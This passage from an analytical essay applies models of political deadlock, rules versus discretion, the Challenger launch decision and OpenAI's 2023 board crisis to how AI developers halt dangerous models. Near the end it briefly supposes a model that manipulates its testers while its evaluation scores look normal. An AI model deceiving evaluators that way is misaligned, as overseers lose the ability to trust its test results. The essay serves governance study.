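| 50% | $1 million | 20 days | $40 million | $40 million |
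| 90% | $0.2 million | 100 days | $40 million | $360 million |

The factions' total losses are the same in every row because they hold out longer when delay harms them less. The longer delay increases only the outsiders' losses. Similarly, Alesina and Drazen find that a country that protects its people from inflation, for instance by linking payments to prices, tends to put off ending it.

Apart from any help in gathering evidence, a provisional stop changes who loses from delay. While the model stays on sale, each day of argument harms its victims. Once someone halts it, the company loses revenue each day instead, which moves the factions from the bottom row of the table towards the top. But the loss may fall mainly on one faction, and the other can then wait.

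Sharing the cost more evenly also shortens the delay. If the side that gives in paid $55 million and the other $45 million, winning would be worth only $10 million and the expected delay would fall to two and a half days. With an equal split, neither side would gain by waiting. Alesina and Drazen prove the same result in their model and treat the gap between the two shares as a measure of how polarised a society is.

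In that fuller model, each side knows how much waiting hurts it but not how much it hurts its rival. With each day that neither concedes, both learn that their opponent can endure more than they had thought, and the side that waiting hurts more gives in first. If everybody can see which side that is, it gives in immediately. At an AI developer, a safety faction that plainly can't bear the danger may therefore have to settle at once on its opponents' terms, for example by giving up its own computing capacity to build the replacement. The public benefits from the quick settlement, but the faction learns to look less worried next time.

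A deadline can also backfire. Alesina and Drazen consider a government that threatens to impose a worse outcome on both sides at a fixed date. The threat makes any group still holding out give in on that date, and a coin toss decides who pays. Some groups that would otherwise have conceded shortly before the deadline wait for the toss instead. Similarly, if a board promises to settle a dispute on Monday, factions that would have conceded on Sunday may wait.

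The formula shows which changes lengthen a deadlock, but it is a poor predictor of any particular dispute. Even when the sides are identical, the model has other solutions in which one side gives in immediately, and colleagues who will need each other later may not fight to the end.

Evidence from many countries broadly fits this explanation. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, found that governments were more likely to bring large deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party held a large majority, or when the executive faced fewer constraints. Delay does more harm in a crisis, and strong governments have fewer opponents who can hold out. Eisenhardt found no link between power and speed in the eight computer firms she studied, perhaps because a vice president usually can't block a chief executive, while a president's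 rivals can often block a bill.

### Not knowing who will lose

A majority can vote down a measure that would benefit most of its members, even when none of them misjudges it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this happens when people know roughly how many will lose but not who.

Suppose five division heads vote on whether to withdraw a model. If they withdraw it, the heads of security and safety research are certain to gain 1 each. Of the three product heads, one will gain 1, because that head's division will get the engineers freed by the withdrawal, and the other two will lose 0.8 each. Nobody knows which division will get the engineers.

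Each product head has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.8, so each expects to lose 0.2, since (1 − 0.8 − 0.8)/3 = −0.2. All three vote against the measure, and it fails by 3 votes to 2. Yet three of the five would have gained, and the group's net gain would have been 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. If the product heads had known which of them would gain, the measure would have passed 3 to 2.

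The product heads don't have to be timid to vote this way, since they are only comparing averages. The same three would also vote to cancel the withdrawal if it were set to happen automatically unless a majority objected. The order of events matters more. If the company withdraws the model first and the committee votes a few weeks later, the engineers will already have moved. The lucky product head then joins the two certain winners, and the committee keeps a withdrawal it would have refused to begin.

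Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments there opened their economies to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. These cases illustrate the argument but hardly test it, because businesses may have changed their minds for other reasons.

Uncertainty can also lead people to pass a measure that harms most of them. In another of their examples, 10% of people are sure to gain from a measure. Of the remaining 90%, a little over a fifth will gain 0.3 each and the rest will lose 0.067 each. The average member of that uncertain group expects a small gain of 0.015, so everybody votes in favour, and 70% of the population ends up worse off. Once people have found out how the measure affects them, they can repeal it. But if they reject a good measure, they never learn how it would have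 affected them and have no reason to reconsider. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect uncertainty to favour the status quo over time.

The winners could overcome the losers' opposition by promising to compensate them, but the promise has to bind the company before anyone knows who will need it. In the committee of five, each of the three winners could pay 0.6, which would give each of the two losers 0.9 and leave all five ahead. Without a binding promise, the winners could use their majority to keep the money once the engineers have moved. The product heads may foresee this and vote no anyway.

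A short trial may not show how a permanent measure would affect people. In the formal model, people learn how well they would do under the new conditions only by investing in adapting to them, and some won't do so if they expect the measure to end soon. A product head who thinks an AI model will be back on sale by Wednesday has little reason to reorganise a division, and so learns little about how a permanent withdrawal would affect the division.

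### Challenger and the burden of proof

Sometimes people who want to act have good evidence and the authority to act on it, but face a standard of proof that no evidence could meet. On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had tried to get the launch postponed.

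By that evening the default was to launch. Under NASA's procedure, contractors certified in writing that their equipment was ready, and reviews at successively higher levels followed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a Thiokol manager had signed the certificate for the boosters on 9 January, and it did not mention the O-rings. NASA held its top-level review on 15 January. At 2 p.m. on 27 January the management team decided to go ahead with the countdown and asked its members to call if any problem arose.

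Half an hour later Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss a forecast of temperatures as low as 18°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time. Roger Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* inspecting the boosters from the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, and seeing that a great deal of hot gas had leaked past the seals. He and his colleagues wanted no launch below 53°F.

They raised their concerns with NASA in a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested telling the programme's more senior managers, but Reinartz decided not to, as he later confirmed to the commission.

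A second call began at about 8:45 p.m., and this time Thiokol recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, the NASA officials on the line objected that the engineers couldn't prove the seals would fail. The engineers' data did have a weakness, since gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, though the damage had been much worse in the cold. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA did not accept the recommendation and asked for a reassessment.

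Thiokol's executives then left the call to talk privately with their engineers, who still opposed the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, polled the other executives. Bob Lund, who was in charge of engineering, hesitated, and Mason told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund agreed to the launch. In his account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly judged that seven of the nine statements on the chart Thiokol used to justify its new position were reasons not to launch.

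Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, told The Public's Radio that the demand was impossible to meet. The engineers claimed that cold greatly increased the risk, and evidence of higher risk can't prove that a failure will happen.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between those two claims. If losing a shuttle is 200 times as bad as postponing a launch, postponing is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%. If the engineers' data put the chance at 10%, the risk was twenty times that threshold. But the data was still far from a proof, and the engineers lost because NASA required one. Had NASA instead required proof that the launch was safe, a 10% chance of disaster would have been enough to stop it.

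An AI developer's test team will usually be in the engineers' position. It can show that a model makes a serious attack more likely, but not that the attack will happen. If the team had to prove a model dangerous to stop its release, nearly every model would ship, while requiring proof of safety would stop nearly every release. Neither requirement can replace a threshold agreed in advance.

Thiokol also had financial reasons to avoid a delay. It faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and its $800 million contract was due for renewal that year. The engineers' objections went no higher than Marshall. William Lucas, who ran the centre, said the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass them on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The people who approved the launch also didn't know that a manager at Marshall had waived a formal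 restriction on launching with the O-ring problem six times in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts.

The commission's confidence may come partly from hindsight. The managers on the call knew of earlier launches in which the seals had leaked and the shuttle had returned safely, and nobody investigates launches that go well despite engineers' objections. Still, the argument about the burden of proof doesn't depend on whether the engineers were right about the O-rings. NASA afterwards changed its procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years later, when another shuttle, Columbia, was lost, investigators again put part of the blame on organisational barriers that blocked safety information.

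### Vetoes also block rash action

People often create vetoes deliberately, to keep a group from acting rashly. Tsebelis declines to say whether easy change is good. He argues that someone who likes the current state of affairs will want it to be hard to change. Some scholars also think that frequent intervention makes matters worse. One reason he gives for wanting stability is to protect civil rights once a country has established them.

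A developer's vetoes can protect the public in the same way. If a dangerous model is still unreleased, the default is close to 10, and the head of safety can keep the company above 8 no matter how impatient the others become. Shutting down a model can also be rash. A hospital may rely on the model that a frightened executive wants to withdraw, and the alarming result may come from a faulty test.

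Requiring more people to approve a proposal blocks necessary proposals as well as rash ones. Suppose an executive deciding alone would approve 30% of rash proposals and 80% of necessary ones. If three such executives must all agree and they judge independently, they approve 2.7% of rash proposals (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and 51% of necessary ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Out of a hundred proposals of each kind, the two extra vetoes block about 27 more rash ones and about 29 more necessary ones.

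Whether that exchange is good depends on which mistake is worse. Releasing a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, whereas halting a safe one for a weekend usually costs only money. The reply is therefore persuasive for releases but much weaker for halts, and a developer could require several signatures to release a model and very few to stop it.

The protection also depends on how well the people who hold the veto withstand pressure. Thiokol's refusal might well have stopped the launch if its executives had held to it, but they gave way to their customer that same evening. Three executives who share a bonus, or who all defer to the same founder, won't judge independently, so requiring all three signatures provides little more protection than requiring one.

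### Conditions for deadlock

Giving one person the power to end an argument removes most of these obstacles, because no veto player can then hold out and no committee can vote the measure down. It doesn't resolve the burden of proof, since a chief executive with full authority who asks for certainty before stopping will still carry on, as NASA did.

| Division tends to block a response when | Division need not block it when |
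|---|---|
| The default is to carry on, and someone with a veto is nearly content with that | The default is already safe, or every veto player would prefer a strong response to the default |
| Everyone must agree | A majority or a single person can settle the matter |
| An early half-measure has no end date | The half-measure gives way to a full stop unless the leaders decide otherwise |
| Outsiders bear most of the cost of delay | The factions themselves pay for each day they argue |
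| The side that gives in will bear most of the cost of the response | The company has already agreed how to share that cost |
| Most of those voting fear they may lose, and don't trust promises of compensation | The company has bound itself to compensate the losers, or acts first and votes once it knows who they are |
| Those who want to stop must prove that harm will happen | They need only show that the risk exceeds a stated level |
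| A manager in the middle can keep an objection from going higher | The objection reaches the person who decides |

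## What did OpenAI's leadership split of November 2023 show?

Even when a leadership group avoids deadlock, its decision may not last. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

Much of what is known about those days emerged later. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. Several people involved then testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury in the spring 2026 trial decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial did not settle whose account of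 the dismissal is right.

### Six directors, four votes

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit governed the whole organisation, including its company. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three directors worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever and these three voted to dismiss Altman.

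OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any fellow director without notice or a formal meeting. Three of the board's nine members left in 2023, leaving a board of six on which four votes were a majority. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo by disappearing email, in which he accused Altman of lying persistently and setting executives against each other. He told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he did not check her stories with the other people they involved. One section concerned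 what Altman had said about an internal safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever later admitted that he knew about this only second-hand and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

The independent directors had complaints of their own. Toner testified at the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and concerns from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner had also said on a May 2024 podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman told the court that he was not trying to deceive the board, and he rejected the testimony of the four witnesses who said he had lied to or misled them.

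### From Friday to Wednesday

The directors told Altman he was fired on a video call at about noon on Friday, California time. By his account, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. He testified that he warned them a blog post would throw the company into chaos, and that they answered it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

In the post, OpenAI (2023) named Murati interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". It also announced that Brockman would stop chairing the board but stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

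On Saturday the directors discussed bringing Altman back. News reports said that they agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. They also spoke to Anthropic about a merger. Toner testified that the directors had discussed making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that she thought this "an option worth considering" (Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever recalled that he opposed the merger, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied that she had initiated the call with Anthropic or that the others supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Both agree that there were talks, which ended quickly.

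Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire them, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. Late that night Microsoft, which had promised to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, said it would hire both men to run a new research group.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, threatened to resign unless the board did. Fortune (2023) put the number at 700, and a later count found 745 signatures from 770 employees, about 97%.

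The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would get his board seat back. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a new board whose other members were Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct. On 29 November, Altman and Taylor wrote to staff to confirm Altman's return and say that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board.

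### Why legal power was not enough

Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The directors never lost their formal authority. Without Altman and Brockman, the board had four members, so when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. They could have refused to resign, and neither the staff nor Microsoft could vote them out.

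| Group | Legal power over the chief executive | What it could do in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | Could dismiss and appoint one by majority vote | Little, unless staff would work for the person they appointed |
| Staff | None | Leave together |
| Microsoft | None, and no seat on the board | Hire the staff; it also supplied OpenAI's computing power |
| Other investors | None | Press for Altman's return, while a share sale valuing OpenAI at $86 billion was at risk |

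Microsoft's offer probably did more than anything else to weaken the directors' position. In Alesina and Drazen's model of a war of attrition, the side that suffers more from waiting gives in first. Resigning in protest on Friday would have meant giving up pay. By Monday, employees who resigned could expect to do similar work for the same boss at Microsoft. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if he could not return to OpenAI. The staff therefore had little to lose by waiting, while the directors risked having no organisation left to govern.

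The directors could have resisted the staff's threat if they had been willing to accept its consequences. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. A board that sincerely and unanimously held this view would have been hard to move, but Sutskever did not share it. He said at the trial that he had called for Altman's return as a "Hail Mary" because he feared for the company, according to Observer. The directors had agreed on dismissing Altman but apparently not on how much they would sacrifice to keep him out.

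Witnesses disagree about how far Microsoft used its position. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors, but he described their input as suggestions. They vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. California Insider reported that Musk's lawyer suggested Altman had made Nadella's approval of the new board a condition of coming back, while Altman said he returned at the old board's invitation. Even by Nadella's account, Microsoft, a supplier and investor without a vote, helped choose OpenAI's new directors.

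### Three readings

An example with invented numbers helps to separate the main explanations. Suppose that replacing Altman would have helped OpenAI's mission by 10 units and that losing most of the staff would have harmed it by 100. Dismissing him then made sense only if the chance of a mass departure was below 10%.

If the directors badly underestimated the chance of a mass departure, and did too little to reduce it, the board failed because it was poorly prepared. If replacing Altman would have done no good, or would have done harm, staff and investors corrected a mistake. If a mass departure is likely whenever overseers act against the wishes of staff and investors, safety oversight failed, and better preparation would not have saved it.

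The evidence is strongest for **poor preparation**, and some of it comes from people who wanted Altman gone. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the rush on his colleagues' inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

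The directors had prepared the memo, a public statement and an interim chief executive, but they had no explanation they were willing to give staff, no understanding with Microsoft and no successor who would defend the decision. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, but she testified that the board's process could not be trusted, and she wanted Altman back. According to Big Technology, Toner complained in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that the outcome depended on her.

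The directors also had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Consulting Microsoft or the staff first would have carried a similar risk. The directors might have done better to suspend Altman for two weeks while an outside firm checked the memo. That would have let them act quickly without claiming to have established the facts. Staff might still have walked out, but they would have had less reason to resign over a decision that was not yet final.

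Many people at the time saw the result as the correction of a mistake. Almost every employee wanted the board to resign, and Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had lost no employees or customers. After the review, the new board unanimously concluded that he and Brockman were the right leaders.

Although many employees signed it, the letter is better evidence that staff thought the company would collapse without Altman than that dismissing him was a mistake. Most employees had not seen the board's evidence, and many had a financial reason to want him back because a share sale was at risk. Toner has said that many also feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever's signature shows that a person could think the dismissal justified and still sign to save the company. Murati also supported Altman's return, yet she testified that he had said "one thing to one person and completely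 the opposite to another person", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024). The review is limited because Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw it, and because OpenAI published only a summary. Zilis testified that the public never learned what had really happened.

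Murati said that some problems continued after Altman returned. She said he made decisions too slowly and sometimes made none on controversial matters. If she is right, this matters in a sudden crisis because OpenAI's current procedure relies on the chief executive to settle disagreements.

**A failure of safety oversight** is the hardest explanation to judge. News reports on 22 November linked the dismissal to staff concerns about Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

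This does not fully contradict Toner. A board that depends on the chief executive for its information cannot oversee safety if it stops believing him, whether or not any particular model is dangerous. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers hired, similarly said at the trial that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and falsely says that none was needed, even if the model turns out to be safe. However, Schizer was assuming facts that Musk's side still had to prove, and Sutskever's evidence on the GPT-4 Turbo review was second-hand.

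The outcome gives some support to the pessimistic view. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure was supposed to resist pressure from investors, and the first time the board used its strongest power against their wishes, most of the directors lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. But a single case cannot show that every such attempt would fail. The directors gave staff almost no reason to support them, so nobody learned how employees would respond to a board that explained itself well. Poor preparation therefore explains the speed of the defeat better than any general weakness in nonprofit oversight, though a careful board might have lost too.

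These witnesses have an interest in how people remember the episode. The directors who left have reputations to defend, and Altman has his job. Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, 97.9 WEVE reported. His criticism of Altman carries some extra weight because it could lower the value of that stake.

### What the case can say about a dangerous model

In November 2023, the directors were deciding who should lead OpenAI, not responding to an alarming test result or an attack. Sutskever had been considering the dismissal for a year, and no outside event set the deadline. The directors chose when to act and then hurried, which shocked the staff, Microsoft and the people they asked to run the company. The case is therefore mainly useful as evidence about whether a board can enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. It provides little evidence about how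 fast a divided developer would respond to a dangerous model.

A board that halted a model for a week would ask much less of its staff than OpenAI's did. Employees would keep their leader, their jobs and probably most of the value of their shares. They might also side with the board if it could show them evidence of danger. But chief executives obey a board's smaller orders partly because it can dismiss them if they don't. If everyone expects a dismissal to be reversed within a week, the chief executive has less reason to obey an order to halt a model.

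### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In March 2024 OpenAI announced new corporate governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors to report problems. The board also created more committees, including one on the company's mission and strategy. It elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, the head of Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, less than four months after he had agreed to return without a seat.

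The hotline gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive, which could help with one of the old board's main difficulties. A larger and more experienced board may also make fewer procedural mistakes. These changes did not give directors a way to counter a mass resignation, and perhaps no governance reform could, since employees are free to leave. The safety committee's current power to stop a release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because staff lose much less from a late product than from losing a leader they want to keep.

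## When is it better to bind oneself in advance than to decide on the day?

The directors who dismissed Altman had decided very little in advance, so they were free to choose what to do and when. A rule agreed in advance takes away some of that freedom. AI developers already write such rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might promise tighter security and real-time monitoring if tests show that a model can help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

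Leaders who decide on the day know everything that the people who wrote the rule knew, and usually more, so it isn't obvious why a company would bind itself in advance. Most of the theory comes from economists, who have argued for decades about whether central banks should follow fixed rules when they set interest rates.

### Why a good plan comes apart

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by always choosing whatever is best at the time than by following a rule set in advance. This can happen even if everyone agrees on the government's goals and it knows exactly what its actions will do. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that the result was surprising because it doesn't depend on a greedy ruler or on citizens wanting different things, which are the natural reasons to complain about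 a government.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government announces that it will never build dams. Builders expect it to change its mind once people live there, so they build houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams. Each of its decisions was the best one available at the time, yet a law against building on the plain would have produced a better result. This is *time inconsistency*: the plan that is best beforehand stops being the best choice when it is time to carry it out.

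The same thing can happen before a product launch. Suppose a product team could spend $0.5 million on a fallback, such as keeping the previous model ready for customers. The final safety test has a 20% chance of raising an alarm. Calling off the launch would then cost the company $2 million with the fallback and $10 million without it. Launching despite the alarm would do outsiders $6 million of harm on average. The company's leaders count that harm in full, but the product team counts only the company's costs.

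If the leaders decide on the day, they will call off the launch when there is a fallback, because that loses $2 million rather than $6 million. Without a fallback they will go ahead, because that loses $6 million rather than $10 million. The team can predict this, so it doesn't prepare a fallback, and the expected loss is 20% of $6 million, or $1.2 million.

Now suppose a rule forces the company to call off the launch after any alarm. Without a fallback, the team expects the rule to cost $2 million (20% of $10 million). With a fallback, it expects to lose $0.9 million ($0.5 million for the fallback plus 20% of $2 million), so it prepares one. The expected loss falls from $1.2 million, when the leaders were free to choose, to $0.9 million, even though those leaders had made no mistake.

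A separate, simpler argument for binding is that leaders may well lose their nerve on launch day, when the revenue is close and a rival may be about to release something similar. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't depend on this, and they stressed that their policymakers were neither short-sighted nor "stupid or evil". Choosing braver leaders might prevent a loss of nerve, but it wouldn't change what the product team expects.

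Their argument applies only if somebody acts earlier based on what they expect the later decision to be. If nobody could have prepared differently for a shock, the case for a rule has to rest on speed or on the leaders' weakness.

### Rules that leaders can break at a price

A rule that requires a stop after every alarm will sometimes stop a launch that should go ahead. Suppose that in one alarm out of ten, the new model also repairs a flaw that criminals are exploiting in the old one. Calling off the launch in those cases would cost $50 million, with or without a fallback. With these cases included, the rigid rule has an expected cost of $1.86 million, more than letting the leaders choose.

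The company could instead add an escape clause that lets its leaders break the rule but cuts their bonuses by $8 million if they do.

| Arrangement | Team prepares a fallback | After an ordinary alarm | After an exceptional alarm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders choose on the day | No | Launch | Launch | $1.20 million |
| Rigid rule | Yes | Stop | Stop | $1.86 million |
| Rule with an $8 million penalty | Yes | Stop | Launch | $0.98 million |

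The penalty only moves money from the leaders to the company, so it does not count as a loss. It needs to be between $4 million and $44 million. If the team has prepared no fallback, breaking the rule after an ordinary alarm saves $4 million, so a smaller penalty would not deter the leaders and the team would again skip the fallback. Breaking the rule in the exceptional case saves $44 million, so a larger penalty would deter the leaders even then and make the rule rigid again.

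In 1992 Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed this choice for central banks. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can still dismiss or override the banker if it accepts some harm to itself. In ordinary times the prospect of that harm deters the government, and the banker keeps inflation low. In an extreme shock the banker gives way just far enough that the government would no longer gain by overriding. This arrangement can work better than either a banker whom nobody can overrule or a government that decides everything itself. The government in this theory never has to use its power, as Lohmann explained in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003).

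An AI developer might let its chief executive overrule a safety officer only by defending the decision in writing to the board. If Lohmann is right, the officer would hold firm over ordinary alarms and give way in extreme cases. An outsider who found no record of an override could not conclude that the officer had always prevailed, because the officer might have given way before being overruled.

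Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, studied a central bank that follows a simple rule in normal times and overrides it, accepting a penalty, after large shocks that nobody understands well. They found that this mixture can beat both a rigid rule and free choice, but the rigid rule does better if the temptation to depart from it is strong or the shocks are small. The penalty for an override also has to be "large enough but not too large", and they suspected that only experiment could establish the right level. Central banks make many decisions a year and can adjust, but an AI developer might have only a few serious alarms to learn from.

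### Stop at once, or deliberate first?

Once an alarm has sounded, it is too late to influence anyone's preparations. The leaders then have to decide whether to stop the model at once or talk first.

Suppose the alarm is real with probability *p*. A needless stop causes a loss of *F*, each hour of delay in a real case causes a loss of *H*, and the leaders would deliberate for *d* hours.

1. If they stop at once, the stop is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*F*.
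2. If they deliberate first, the delay does harm only when the alarm is real, so the average cost is *pHd*.
3. Stopping at once is better when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pHd*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *F*/(*F* + *Hd*).

The cost of a justified stop appears on neither side, because the company pays it in both cases.

If a needless stop costs $2 million, each hour of delay in a real emergency costs $3 million and deliberation takes ten hours, stopping at once costs less on average when the chance that the alarm is real is above 2/(2 + 30), or 6.25%. At that threshold, 15 out of 16 alarms are false, and stopping for all 15 costs $30 million, the same as waiting ten hours on the real one. If the chance that the alarm is real is 20%, stopping at once costs $1.6 million on average and deliberating costs $6 million.

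The threshold rises to 40% if the leaders can decide in one hour, or if they take ten hours but count only a tenth of the harm, as they might when outsiders bear the rest. Arguing over whose losses count can easily take ten hours by itself, which is another reason to set the threshold before any alarm.

A long review favours stopping only if a needless stop costs the same however long it lasts. If it instead costs $0.2 million an hour and ends when the review does, the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 3), or 6.25%, whether the review takes one hour or fifty. Real stops probably fall between these two cases, since some customers may not come back after losing a service for even an hour.

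The calculation leaves out several things, including harm from the stop itself, for example to a hospital that relies on the model. If that harm raises the cost of a needless stop to $10 million, the threshold rises from 6.25% to 25%. It should rise further, because even when the danger is real, an early stop leaves the hospital without the model for ten extra hours.

Another omission is the effect of false alarms on the people who must carry out the stops. After a dozen needless halts, staff may carry out the next one slowly, and testers may hold back doubtful results to avoid causing another. The company would then be less protected when an alarm is real. It could add an allowance for lost trust to *F*, but any figure would be a guess.

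The calculation also assumes that every hour of delay is equally harmful and that the truth emerges after *d* hours. But an attack might do most of its damage in the first ten minutes, and some disputes about a model's abilities will remain unresolved however long leaders meet. The formula is therefore most useful for showing leaders how confident they need to be, which is often much less than they would like.

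### Dangers that nobody foresaw

Rules can only name dangers that the people writing them have thought of. Flood and Isard accepted that a central bank can write down its response to familiar events, but thought it "far fetched" to commit in advance to a response to wars, financial panics or major inventions. In *Rules versus Discretion*, Kocherlakota (2016), a former member of the committee that sets American interest rates, gives the example of the French bank BNP Paribas, which suddenly closed three investment funds in August 2007. The right response depended on many details that would have been hard to write into any rule.

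This objection is strong against rules that lay down a complete response, but weaker against a provisional stop, because people can halt a model without knowing what is wrong with it. Developers can also define the trigger by an effect instead of a cause. A trigger such as "any model that acts on an outside system without permission" covers methods that nobody has imagined.

Some dangers will still not match any trigger. A model might be unexpectedly good at manipulating its testers, for example, while every score on the company's list looks normal. The company would then have no rule for what to do, but it can still help to have agreed in advance who decides.

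### Gaming the trigger and rewriting the rule

If a score above 60 triggers a pre-agreed rule, the product team has a reason to keep the score lower. It might choose whichever of two tests is likely to give the lower score, or delay testing until after the launch. In *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (2016), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, calls such evasion endemic in finance. He concludes that rules for banks must also cover "shadow banks", firms that do much the same work without legally being banks.

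If the rule used a vague phrase such as "serious danger" instead of the number, leaders could still game it by arguing on the night about what the phrase means. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. A developer could keep the number and allow judgement only to make the rule stricter, so that the head of safety could stop a model that scored 59 but nobody could keep one on sale at 61. This would make gaming less rewarding but wouldn't end it, because the head of safety would still have to suspect that something was wrong with the 59. It would also help if people who gain nothing from the launch chose and ran the tests.

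Leaders who dislike a rule can often rewrite it instead of gaming it. *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that AI developers have done so, sometimes without disclosing the change. Lohmann considered the same problem in central banking. Governments can create and abolish monetary institutions by decree, yet they sometimes make great sacrifices to keep them. She explains this by *audience costs*, the penalties that people watching a promise can impose on whoever breaks it. For example, a government that abandons a fixed exchange rate may lose votes, and investors may move their money abroad.

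Voters can punish a government by removing it but can't easily tell a good excuse from a bad one, while specialists can tell but have less power to punish. Lohmann points to Germany's central bank, which announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. The bank explained each miss to specialists and kept its reputation.

An AI developer's audience might include its employees, large customers, regulators and outside researchers. If they notice when the company rewrites a rule and can punish it for doing so, the rule has some force even though the company wrote it. Otherwise, the objection holds. Lohmann blames weak audiences for the poor record of the International Monetary Fund, whose borrowers often fail to keep the conditions on their loans. Her cases illustrate the theory without testing it, but the theory does at least suggest checking who would notice a rewrite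 and whether they could punish it.

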